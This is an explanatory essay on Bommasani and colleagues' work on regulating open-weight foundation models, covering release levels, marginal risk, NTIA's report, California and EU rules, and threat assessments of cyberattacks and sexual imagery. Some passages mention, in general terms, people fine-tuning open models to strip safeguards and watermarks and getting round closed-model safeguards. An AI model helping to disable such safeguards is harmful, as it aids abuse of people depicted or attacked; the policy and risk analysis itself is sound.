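# Bommasani and co-authors on rules for open foundation models and the uneven burden they can impose

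## What the policy brief and the Science article argue

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a very large body of data and that people can adapt to many uses. Examples include the models behind chatbots and image generators. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run it. Some developers publish these weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and offer the model only through a website or a programming interface (API), or not at all. Here, a foundation model is open if anyone can download its weights, whether or not its developer also releases the code and training data. Otherwise, it is closed.

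In autumn 2023, governments were deciding whether this difference should matter in law. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October, took no position on whether open models were riskier than closed ones. It directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to consult the public and report back. NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), appeared the following July. In Europe, negotiators reached a compromise on the EU AI Act in early December. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, had also issued guidelines recommending against open release of the most capable models.

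*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) is a short policy brief that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published on 13 December 2023. It drew on a workshop held that September. Six of its ten authors worked at Stanford and the others at Princeton, MIT and Georgetown, in fields that included computer science, law and political science. The same ten people published a three-page article under the same title in the journal *Science* on 11 October 2024.

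### Levels of release

Developers can release a model to different degrees, since they can share the weights, the code and the training data separately, with everyone or with chosen people. In the brief, Bommasani and colleagues describe seven levels of release, adapted from earlier work by Irene Solaiman, and give an example of each as of 2023.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Open or closed |
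|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google DeepMind) | Closed |
| Hosted access | Use through a website | Pi (Inflection) | Closed |
| API access | Use from their own software | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Closed |
| API access with fine-tuning | The same, plus further training on the developer's servers | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Closed |
| Weights available | A copy of the model to run and change | Llama 2 (Meta) | Open |
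| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | The ingredients as well, under a licence that forbids some uses | BLOOM (BigScience) | Open |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | The ingredients, free for any use | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | Open |

Bommasani and co-authors separate closed models from open ones between the fourth and fifth rows of the table, as the executive order did, because closed developers keep more control after release. A closed developer that discovers misuse can move back up the table, for instance by withdrawing an API. An open developer cannot. It can attach conditions to the download, but a malicious user can ignore them.

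An open model also differs from open-source software. The standard definition of open-source software rules out restrictions on particular users or uses, whereas Meta barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using Llama 2 under its ordinary licence. Fully open releases have remained rare since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

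Bommasani and colleagues added two warnings about the line they drew between open and closed models. Closed models can also be misused, because determined users can get around their safeguards. And a rule that covers only weights can miss some of the risk, because a hostile group could use published data and source code to train a comparable model and cause comparable harm without downloading any weights. That route is much more expensive than adapting a finished model, so it probably matters most for small models and well-funded groups. Bommasani and colleagues asked lawmakers to take care over the legal definition because one based on weights alone would leave this gap.

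### Why release matters to a regulator

NTIA described three consequences of publishing a model's weights. First, people can customise the model, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. This takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch, and it can remove safeguards as well as add a language. Second, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or moderate its use. Deleting the file from a hosting site does little once others have copies, and the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. Third, people can run the model on their own machines. A hospital can then keep patient data in-house, but the developer can no longer see how the model is used.

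The same features therefore produce both the benefits and the difficulties. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a longer companion paper, listed five distinctive properties of open models: broader access, greater customisability, local use, weights that nobody can recall and weaker monitoring. Monitoring is weaker rather than absent. NTIA observed that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests and similar legal tools can work. These tools can do almost nothing about a small image model on a home computer.

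This is why rules about use affect the two groups differently. A closed developer can at least try to meet a duty to prevent some use, or to answer for it, by screening requests and closing accounts. An open developer can meet that duty only before release.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning in the brief can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Open models benefit society by distributing power, speeding up innovation and making AI more transparent.
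2. For most kinds of harm, there is little evidence that open models add risk beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as search engines, already pose.
3. Several proposed rules that never mention open models would still burden open developers more than closed ones.
4. Lawmakers should therefore weigh that cost before they act, and should consult open developers directly.

The second premise concerns marginal risk, the risk that an open release adds to some stated baseline. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence of this risk was too thin to justify restrictions, though they did not claim that the risk is zero. They made an exception for sexual imagery of real people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material, where open image generators had already done documented harm. Even there, they suggested that intervention might work better downstream, such as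 on the platforms where people share either the images or the models that make them.

They gave three examples for the third premise: liability for what others do with a model, duties to mark AI-generated content so that people can trace it, and legal risk for developers who publish their training data. They added that open developers tend to have fewer resources than the largest AI companies, most of which are closed.

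The third premise depends partly on the second, because an uneven burden is not in itself a flaw in a rule. A pollution law that applies to every factory costs the dirtiest ones most, and few people object. If open release does add to a harm, a rule against that harm should burden open developers more. The third premise counts against a rule only when the second holds for the harm in question, or when the burden does nothing to reduce harm. A lack of evidence is also weaker than evidence of safety, so a cautious lawmaker could fully accept the second premise and still want protection against a rare catastrophe.

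The conclusion is modest, since policymakers could weigh a rule's burden, consult those who bear it, and still pass the rule. Bommasani and co-authors went further at times. They wrote that policy should support open models, and in a blog post that week, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, members of the team said that provenance duties and downstream liability would amount to "a de facto ban". The brief says more cautiously that such rules "may suppress" open development.

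European negotiators had by then moved some way in the same direction. As Bommasani and co-authors read it, the AI Act compromise appeared to exempt open models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Open Future, in a commentary also titled *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, welcomed the brief as support for targeted exemptions and pointed out that the compromise had avoided both downstream liability and the licensing of developers.

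### How well the three benefits hold up

Bommasani and co-authors argue that open models distribute power. A closed developer decides which uses to allow and can favour its own products in the markets that depend on its model. With an open model, the people using it make those decisions. Bommasani and co-authors also worried that many products would rely on one model and share its faults. Open models offer this benefit only if they are good enough to switch to, and by September 2026 they were. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price.

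Tan and Vincent (2025) argue that open-source software has always depended on sponsors, employers and subsidies, and that this arrangement is breaking down for the largest AI models because they cost so much to train. Downloadable weights give people power over a model that already exists, but no say in whether its developer releases another.

The brief's strongest point about innovation is that some research needs direct access to model weights, including work on how models operate internally and some forms of security testing. As NTIA noted, a developer could provide that access without public release by giving the weights only to vetted researchers. That would exclude the small firms that Bommasani and co-authors also had in mind, which want a cheaper model to build on. The brief's economic figures are weaker evidence. A European Commission estimate that about €1 billion invested in open-source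 software added between €65 billion and €95 billion to the European economy concerns software, and Bommasani and co-authors stress that models differ from software. A $1.3 trillion market forecast covers all generative AI, including closed models.

Bommasani and colleagues had a direct measurement for one benefit of open models, transparency. Several of them run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their models. In the 2023 edition, which the researchers cited, open developers scored 20 points higher than closed ones on average. That edition covered only ten companies, and three counted as open: Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI.

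In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies against heavily revised indicators. The five open developers still led, with an average of about 50 against 35 for the eight closed ones, but their lead comes from two companies, IBM with 95 and AI21 Labs with 66. The other three, which are the most influential open developers, scored poorly, with DeepSeek at 32, Meta at 31 and Alibaba at 26. The closed group has the higher median, and one closed developer, Writer, scored 72.

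The link between open weights and transparency can weaken quickly. Among the companies assessed in every edition of the index, Meta had the highest score at the start, but its score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, when it published no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by Bommasani, Liang and two colleagues, cautions against assuming that a company that releases weights will be open about its practices in general. However, the index leaves out non-profit and academic developers, some of which, such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, also publish their training data. Even so, the 20-point figure should no longer be quoted as though it described open developers in general. Lawmakers who want disclosure would do better to require it than to expect it to follow from open weights.

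### The Science article

In the abstract of *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (2024), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues kept much of the brief's wording but put more emphasis on the third premise. They wrote that "most" proposals, rather than "many" as in 2023, do not mention open models by name. They named Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, and presented the article as an illustration of the tensions that arise when such proposals damage the "innovation ecosystem" around open models. They listed competition, innovation and the distribution of power as benefits, but not transparency. They described possible distinct risks as an emerging concern and did not use the term "marginal risk".

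### How NTIA used marginal risk

By then, commenters had also urged the US government directly to assess marginal risk. A group led from Stanford did so in March 2024 in Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), which answered the agency's call for comments. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made similar requests. Several of these commenters release open models or campaign for them, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which focuses on biological threats, also supported the idea.

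NTIA adopted the idea and made it stricter. Its subject was "dual-use" foundation models, roughly those large and capable enough to pose serious security risks if misused. A risk or benefit of open weights counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is larger for models with widely available weights than for comparable closed models.
2. It is larger for dual-use models than for smaller AI models or for other technologies, such as search engines.
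3. It comes from future open models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

The first two conditions follow the comparisons in the brief, with smaller AI models added. The third is new. The agency included it because nobody can recall weights that are already out, so a restriction does the most good when applied to models not yet released. Officials also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

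Almost nothing could pass all three tests on the evidence that existed in 2024, because researchers mostly study models that are already available. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as calling it "extremely difficult" to measure marginal risks and benefits, even for someone who could predict perfectly how well future models would perform. NTIA therefore concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended that the government gather evidence, track how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, and set thresholds for action, which could include limiting access. It also conceded that, under this approach, proof that a restriction was needed might arrive only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability.

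## How to test whether a rule falls harder on open developers

Bommasani and colleagues gave three examples of uneven burden but no method for finding it in other rules. Their reasoning suggests four questions, though they did not list or order them this way. "Downstream use" here means whatever other people do with a model after its developer releases it.

1. What does the rule require, and of whom?
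2. Does meeting it take control over downstream use?
3. Who has that control?
4. What does failure cost, and who can afford it?

The early answers often show whether a rule falls harder on open developers. Any developer can test a model before release, so a duty to test burdens open and closed developers about equally. A duty to stop people from making certain images falls harder on open developers, because it requires control that they give up on release. The size of the penalty determines how much this difference matters in practice. A small fine may change nothing, but a large one may persuade a developer not to publish the model.

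### The three examples in the brief

Liability for downstream use is the clearest example. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a US AI Act that, as Bommasani and colleagues read it, could make developers liable for harm. A closed developer can reduce that risk by policing its users and can charge prices that cover the rest, while an open developer cannot police its users and often earns nothing from the model.

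Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that some closed developers had enough control to protect their customers against copyright claims, as Microsoft and Google had promised to do. But these promises are weak evidence of whether a company could bear the cost of a fraud or a cyberattack, and they depend on a company's wealth as well as its control.

The burden on open developers also depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, a developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, whereas under negligence it pays only if it was careless. In a negligence case, a court would probably focus mainly on what an open developer did before release, when it still had control. Strict liability is therefore a much greater risk for an open developer than negligence.

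California has since changed its liability law without making developers liable for every misuse. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) explains that under AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their own actions did not cause it. Since the law also covers people who modify models, an open developer can point to someone else's changes as the cause.

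The other law, AB 621, lets people depicted in deepfake pornography sue anyone who knowingly facilitates it or recklessly aids and abets it. Damages can reach $250,000 for malicious violations. A developer who publishes a general image model and hears nothing more about its use probably lacks the required knowledge. Recklessness is harder to rule out, particularly if the developer knows that people already use similar models to make deepfake pornography.

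SB 1119, a newer California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, places liability on whoever runs the service. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that children, or their parents on their behalf, can sue when a companion chatbot service harms them by violating the law. A developer whose weights are used in someone else's chatbot does not run that service, so this kind of rule creates little uneven burden.

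The second example is content provenance, which is information showing where a piece of content came from and whether AI made or changed it. Developers can supply it with a watermark, a hidden signal that software can read. Compressing an image or adding noise can destroy the watermark whichever model made the image, so this weakness affects open and closed developers alike. But anyone who has an open model's weights and code can also change the model so that it never adds the watermark, a problem closed developers don't have.

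Bommasani and colleagues noted that the watermarks then available for language models did not survive fine-tuning. A closed developer can add the mark on its own servers before a customer receives the output, but an open developer relies on people leaving the marking step in place. They expected better results from marking trustworthy content, such as genuine photographs, because only honest people need to cooperate.

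Their last example concerns training data. Plaintiffs sued the image-model company Stability AI for using datasets that allegedly included their work. The datasets came from LAION, a non-profit that publishes large collections of links to captioned images. A company that trained on the same images in secret would have run less legal risk. This difference doesn't depend on downstream use, so a reader testing a rule also has to consider how anyone would prove a breach. If the proof comes from what developers publish, those who disclose more face more risk under the rule.

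This burden falls on fewer developers, since most companies that publish weights keep their data private. Keeping data private also protects a developer only partly, because a court can order it to hand over evidence during a lawsuit.

Bommasani and colleagues suggested that mandatory disclosure might remove the advantage of secrecy. In June 2026 California lawmakers were again considering a disclosure bill, AB 412, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist and that nobody could realistically obtain it. If so, the bill would stop penalizing openness but would burden everyone who trains on material of uncertain origin. A duty to name the main datasets would be easier to meet and would still reduce the advantage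 of secrecy.

### A full example: California's AI Transparency Act

California lawmakers passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024, expanded it in 2025 and revised it again in SB 1000. The latest change was made on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), which analyzes a June draft, describes the state's plan in three steps: label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and show people the labels online.

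The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) has published, covers any person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Until September, the Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Someone who adapts an open image model and posts the result for download now appears to have the same duties as a company with millions of customers. There are three main ones:

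- **Marking.** The provider must put a hidden mark in every image, video or audio file that its system creates or substantially alters. Text needs no mark. The mark has to identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and it must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove".
- **Checking.** The provider must offer a free tool that lets people upload a file, or link to one, and find out whether the provider's system made or altered it.
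- **Licensing.** The provider must tell licensees about their obligations, and must act if it learns that a licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies.

Suppose that a hobbyist publishes the weights of an image model, while a company offers a similar model through its website.

| | Company with a hosted model | Hobbyist who publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Marking images | Adds the mark on its own servers | Can supply a marking step, but others can remove it |
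| Offering a checking tool | Builds one, or links to another from its website | Can point to another tool, but may have no user interface for the link |
| Finding violations | Can inspect what its servers produce | Usually depends on someone reporting them |
| Correcting a fault | Updates the model once for everyone | Can publish a new version, but cannot replace old copies |
| Penalty for 30 days | $150,000 | $150,000 |

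The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for a provider, so 30 days cost $150,000. A provider that loses in court also pays the other side's legal costs. The company might treat these costs as a business expense, but the hobbyist might have to pay them without having earned anything from the model.

An open developer's main protection in SB 1000 is that the marking duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". Lawmakers put this phrase at the front of the provision, so it qualifies the whole duty, including the requirement that the mark be very hard to remove, but they did not define it. On a generous reading, a publisher who builds marking into the model has done everything feasible, even if others can remove it. On a strict reading, marking is feasible for anyone willing to host the model instead of publishing it.

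The strict reading would come close to banning open image models. Lawmakers probably did not intend that, since they also wrote rules for sites that host weights and for licensees who modify systems, and those rules make little sense unless people can lawfully publish such models. Still, a hobbyist cannot be sure how a court would read the phrase.

The feasibility phrase does not cover the checking tool. A provider can direct people to a compatible tool run by someone else instead of building one, which helps small developers considerably. But users must be able to reach that tool through the "user interface" of the provider's system. A file of weights has no interface, and it is unclear whether a link on the download page would be enough.

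The licensing duty changed most on its way into law. The previous text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, required a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the marking. The June draft of SB 1000 kept this requirement but cut the deadline to 72 hours. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, which is why people can safely build on others' code. They preferred the approach of the EU's transparency code, under which they said a notice in the documentation is enough.

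In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026), Bradley Kühn rejected the objection on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software. He argued that permissive licences such as MIT let distributors add their own terms, and that the GPL, which requires people to share modified versions under the same licence, already ends when someone violates it. He added that GitHub had not named any system that the rule would stop anyone from distributing. He also considered the dispute moot because widely used AI systems are proprietary services. That is true of most chatbots, but he overlooks image models that people download and run themselves.

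The enacted version meets most of the coalition's objection. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the rules must, within 72 hours, either end the licence or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to report that it has fixed the system or stopped using it. If it does neither, or fails to report, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. A developer with an irrevocable licence can therefore send a notice instead of ending the licence. Under the Act, providers also need not monitor their licensees, so a hobbyist who never learns who downloaded the model will rarely have to act.

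The greater threat to small publishers may come from the sites they depend on. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), a site that offers model weights for download must not "knowingly" make available a system that does not place the required marks. This duty begins on 1 January 2027 and has no size threshold. SB 1000 left it unchanged. Another amendment signed the same day also left it unchanged and altered only the section on large online platforms, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2713* (2026).

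Removing the million-user threshold still widens the hosting duty. Until September, only the largest providers had to place marks, so a hosting site could reasonably ignore almost all the other models it carried. Now it may have to remove any publisher's image model once it knows the model does not comply. The word "knowingly" means the site does not have to inspect every file, and hosting sites are not among those whose violations are counted again each day. But a cautious site might still demand a declaration from every uploader or remove models when in doubt. A hobbyist's model could then lose most of its audience even if the hobbyist is never fined.

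### Exemptions in other laws

California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating-system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this easily. Derek Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many versions of the free operating system Linux come from volunteers or small teams, and that some have no central accounts.

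Legislators responded with AB 1856, which excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. CyberInsider reported votes of 39–0 in the Senate and 69–0 in the Assembly in late August 2026. The bill would become law without Newsom's signature after 30 September unless he vetoed it, according to the timetable WilmerHale describes. Slater notes that Colorado adopted a similar exemption.

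An exemption based on licences is easy to apply, but a large company can qualify for it as easily as a volunteer can. This may not weaken the law on age signals much, because that law still covers the companies behind most phones and home computers. The same exemption would weaken the AI Transparency Act more, because it would remove the marking duty from the models whose marks people can most easily strip.

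Article 53 of the EU AI Act excuses developers of freely licensed open models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ floating point operations.

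An open developer can write documentation before release as easily as a closed one, so a lack of control does not justify this exemption. The exemption makes more sense if open developers already publish much of the same information. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. But the recent transparency scores of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are a reason not to assume open developers will volunteer much more.

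### When an unequal burden is fair

An uneven burden can be fair where open release adds to a harm, because open developers chose to give up control. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For AI, that is often the developer before release, since it can remove sexual images from the training data once for every later user. After release, a company that builds an app on the model can usually prevent harm more cheaply than a developer who does not know the app exists.

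The case for an unequal burden is strongest for sexual imagery, the harm for which Bommasani and colleagues made an exception. The Assembly committee's analysis links open-source models to the spread of cheap "nudification" sites and apps, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. Such sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. That February, fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school.

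A marking duty does little about fake nudes. Pupils who share one of a classmate often know it is fake, and a hidden mark does not spare her the humiliation. The app's maker can also leave the mark out. AB 621 fits better because it reaches people who knowingly help to produce the images. Marks are more useful against scams and political deception, which work only if people believe what they see. But the people behind these also have good reason to use a model that leaves no mark.

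The brief's point that open developers tend to be poorer is about size rather than openness, and it is less true than it used to be. Slater reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open weights in summer 2026. OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, according to Mike Masnick (2026), but Anthropic, which had never released an open model, did not.

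A rich company that publishes weights can pay lawyers and build a checking tool, but, like a hobbyist, it cannot recall copies. A small hosted service controls its model but has little money. User thresholds, shared tools and fines that rise with revenue help small developers, whether open or closed. Open developers of any size benefit more from feasibility clauses, the option to send a notice, and duties that begin only when the developer knows of a problem. SB 1000 removed the main protection for small developers and strengthened several protections for open ones, so a small hosted service may have lost more from it than a large open developer did.

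Slater would not exempt open projects from regulation, but he argues that a person's duties should reflect their "actual knowledge and control". He also warns that correcting a badly fitting rule takes legal and technical expertise that many open projects lack. In the case of SB 1000, for example, the Assembly committee recorded no opposition on 16 June, and GitHub's coalition announced its objections about a week later. Large companies with legal staff made that case, and they had less reason to fight for the million-user threshold that protected hobbyists.

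The weakness in Slater's principle is that developers partly choose what they know and control. A developer can remain largely unaware of misuse by never looking for it, and can deliberately give up control by publishing its weights. Lawmakers can allow for this by considering how much control a developer had when it released the model. They could require every developer, open or closed, to test its model, choose its training data carefully and supply a working marking step. Duties concerning later use would then fall on whoever still runs or changes the model.

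## How to assess the risk that open release adds

A rule that burdens open developers more may still be fair if open release adds a lot to the harm, so a reader also has to assess how much it adds. Bommasani and colleagues gave no procedure for this in the policy brief, but Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors published one in February 2024. It is based on threat modelling, a computer security practice in which analysts work out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what defences they would face. Some of the co-authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

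### The six steps

An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and answers six questions about it.

1. What is the threat? A complete answer names the harm, the way someone would use a model to cause it, and the people likely to try, including their skills and money. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding a flaw in software and writing malware are different tasks.
2. How much of this harm already happens without open models? The answer needs some measure of damage to society as well as a few examples.
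3. What defences already exist, and how well do they work? These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws.
4. What evidence is there that open models add risk? The analyst has to show that they make something possible that was not possible before, or that they overwhelm an existing defence. If the comparison is with closed models, the analyst also has to check how well the safeguards on those models work.
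5. How easily could people defend against the added risk? Defences change in response to attacks, and open models may themselves help defenders.
6. What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume? Examples include how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

The risk that an open release adds is the harm expected after the release, once defenders have responded, minus the harm expected without the release. Suppose that scammers send a million fraudulent emails and filters stop 99% of them, so that 10,000 arrive. If an open model lets the scammers send two million, 20,000 arrive, and the release has added 10,000. If filter companies respond by stopping 99.5%, only 10,000 arrive and the release has added none, assuming the companies would not have improved their filters anyway. A researcher who measures only how many emails a model can write cannot tell these outcomes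 apart.

### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and Bommasani applied the steps to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse that people often associate with open models. Two of these types are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Added risk | New defences | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
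| Personalised scam emails | Full | Partial | Missing | Missing | Partial | Missing |
| Malware | Partial | Missing | Partial | Missing | Partial | Missing |
| Disinformation | Full | Partial | Missing | Missing | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | Missing | Partial | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| NCII | Full | Partial | Missing | Partial | Partial | Missing |
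| CSAM | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Only the CSAM study, *Generative ML and CSAM* (2023) by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, was complete. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on forums where people share CSAM. Most of the generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and people had disabled its watermark. The researchers also described harms that do not depend on the number of images, such as offenders making new images of children who have already suffered abuse or claiming that real photographs are fake.

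Most of the other researchers described the threat well but made no comparison. Gopal and colleagues (2023) asked whether open models could help untrained people obtain pandemic viruses, but did not compare the models with information already online. Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But propagandists must also run fake accounts and evade moderators, which probably costs them more than writing.

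An incomplete study can still be right, but it cannot establish by itself that open models add risk. Kapoor and Bommasani did not limit their selection to studies that compared open models with anything else. In *A Revealing Picture* (2023), for example, Lakatos traced the growing use of services that "undress" people in photographs to open models, but did not cover existing defences against NCII. When Kapoor and Bommasani completed all six steps for NCII themselves, they also found that open models added considerable risk. They scored only one study for each harm, so their table covers seven papers and cannot be used to judge whole fields of research.

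### Finding flaws in software

Kapoor and Bommasani worked through two examples in full. The first was the automated discovery of software flaws, by anyone from a lone hacker to a state. Attackers already had good tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. They also pay outsiders to report flaws, and build several layers of protection so that a single flaw is not enough.

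In early 2024, the team knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model. When the team showed code with a known flaw to ChatGPT and the open Llama 2, both found it. The developer of a closed model can watch for such requests but cannot easily tell a criminal from a security engineer. New defences looked promising, since researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer. The team therefore judged the added risk low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improved models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

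These assumptions look weaker now. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November, describes a rise since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were taking software designed for security testing and running it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to models hosted on someone else's servers. The FBI says that criminals and state-sponsored groups both use Artex, the best known of these tools. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC post, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature.

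NCSC's warning is good evidence that attackers use open models, but weaker evidence that open release adds much risk. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access from resellers. An attacker who can do either loses little if one option disappears. But the developer of a closed model can look for resold accounts and close them, whereas nobody can switch off a model that an attacker has downloaded. Open release probably makes these attacks cheaper and harder to stop, but by an unknown amount.

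The attacks also differ from the threat that Kapoor and Bommasani assessed. NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new, and gave a forgotten key and an unprotected API as examples. Finding unknown flaws in software is harder, and open models may still be behind closed ones at it. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model released in January 2026. The model was competitive with the leading closed models of the time on structured security tasks, but not as good at discovering and exploiting flaws.

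Defenders are also finding far more flaws than before. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

The 2024 conclusion may still hold for the discovery of new flaws, but nobody should extend it to automated attacks on poorly protected organisations. To judge the risk from such attacks, a regulator would need to know which models attackers used in a sample of incidents, and how quickly those attackers recovered after a closed developer cut off their access.

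### Sexual images of real people and children

The second example was digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Kapoor and Bommasani identified the likely offenders as individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who target public figures and people they know. People had long used Photoshop to make such images before open foundation models existed, and by 2020 a Telegram bot built on simpler AI had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The main defence was for social media platforms to take the images down, with a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinating takedowns across them.

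For sexual images of particular people, the team did find evidence that open models add risk, and they judged that risk considerable. Anyone with some skill can fine-tune an open image model to produce such images of a chosen person, and once they share that version, people with no skill can use it. Developers of closed models can block such requests, but users of open models can easily remove the block. The team thought new defences would be difficult, because many image models run on a phone or laptop and the existing ones will remain in use whatever later developers do. They thought it more realistic to act against specially adapted models and the spread of the images, though offenders could move to encrypted or anonymous services.

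Figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that tracks CSAM worldwide, support that verdict for images of children. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a total of 4,586 realistic AI-generated images for 2025. IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That is 38% more than in all of 2025. Videos increased even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. IWF cautions that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

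These totals do not show which models people used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which Bommasani co-wrote, provides better evidence on that. Citing IWF and other researchers, it states that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. IWF also notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, when the number of videos jumped. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that open models caused the increase.

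IWF's totals exclude images of adults, so they support the verdict on NCII only indirectly. Reports to Report Remove, a service that helps stop explicit images of children from circulating online, give a closer indication. By October 2026, it had received more reports that year from children about faked or altered images of themselves than in all of 2025.

### Choosing where to intervene

The assessment can also help lawmakers decide where to act. Bommasani and colleagues looked for choke points, the steps toward a harm where someone can stop it. For disinformation, they pointed to the online platforms that control how many people see a message, since spreading a message is harder than writing it. For biological weapons, they pointed to the physical work of making a pathogen in a laboratory and releasing it, which someone with instructions would still have to do. Companies that sell custom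 DNA can therefore check who is buying. Biden's 2023 executive order aimed to strengthen those checks.

This approach works best when a few companies control the choke point. It is much harder to apply in cybersecurity. NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, but a huge number of organisations would each have to follow it, and many have neglected it for years. Far fewer developers release highly capable open models, so a government might find them easier to regulate. However, some of these developers work in other countries, and their earlier models are already in circulation.

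DNA screening also matters more if models become better at giving biological advice. When Kapoor and Bommasani wrote, Mouton and colleagues (2024) and Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) had found that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet. Those findings are old for this field, and Casper and colleagues note that closed developers have since reported that their models are approaching critical risk thresholds. They also cite estimates that open models are only 6 to 12 months behind closed ones.

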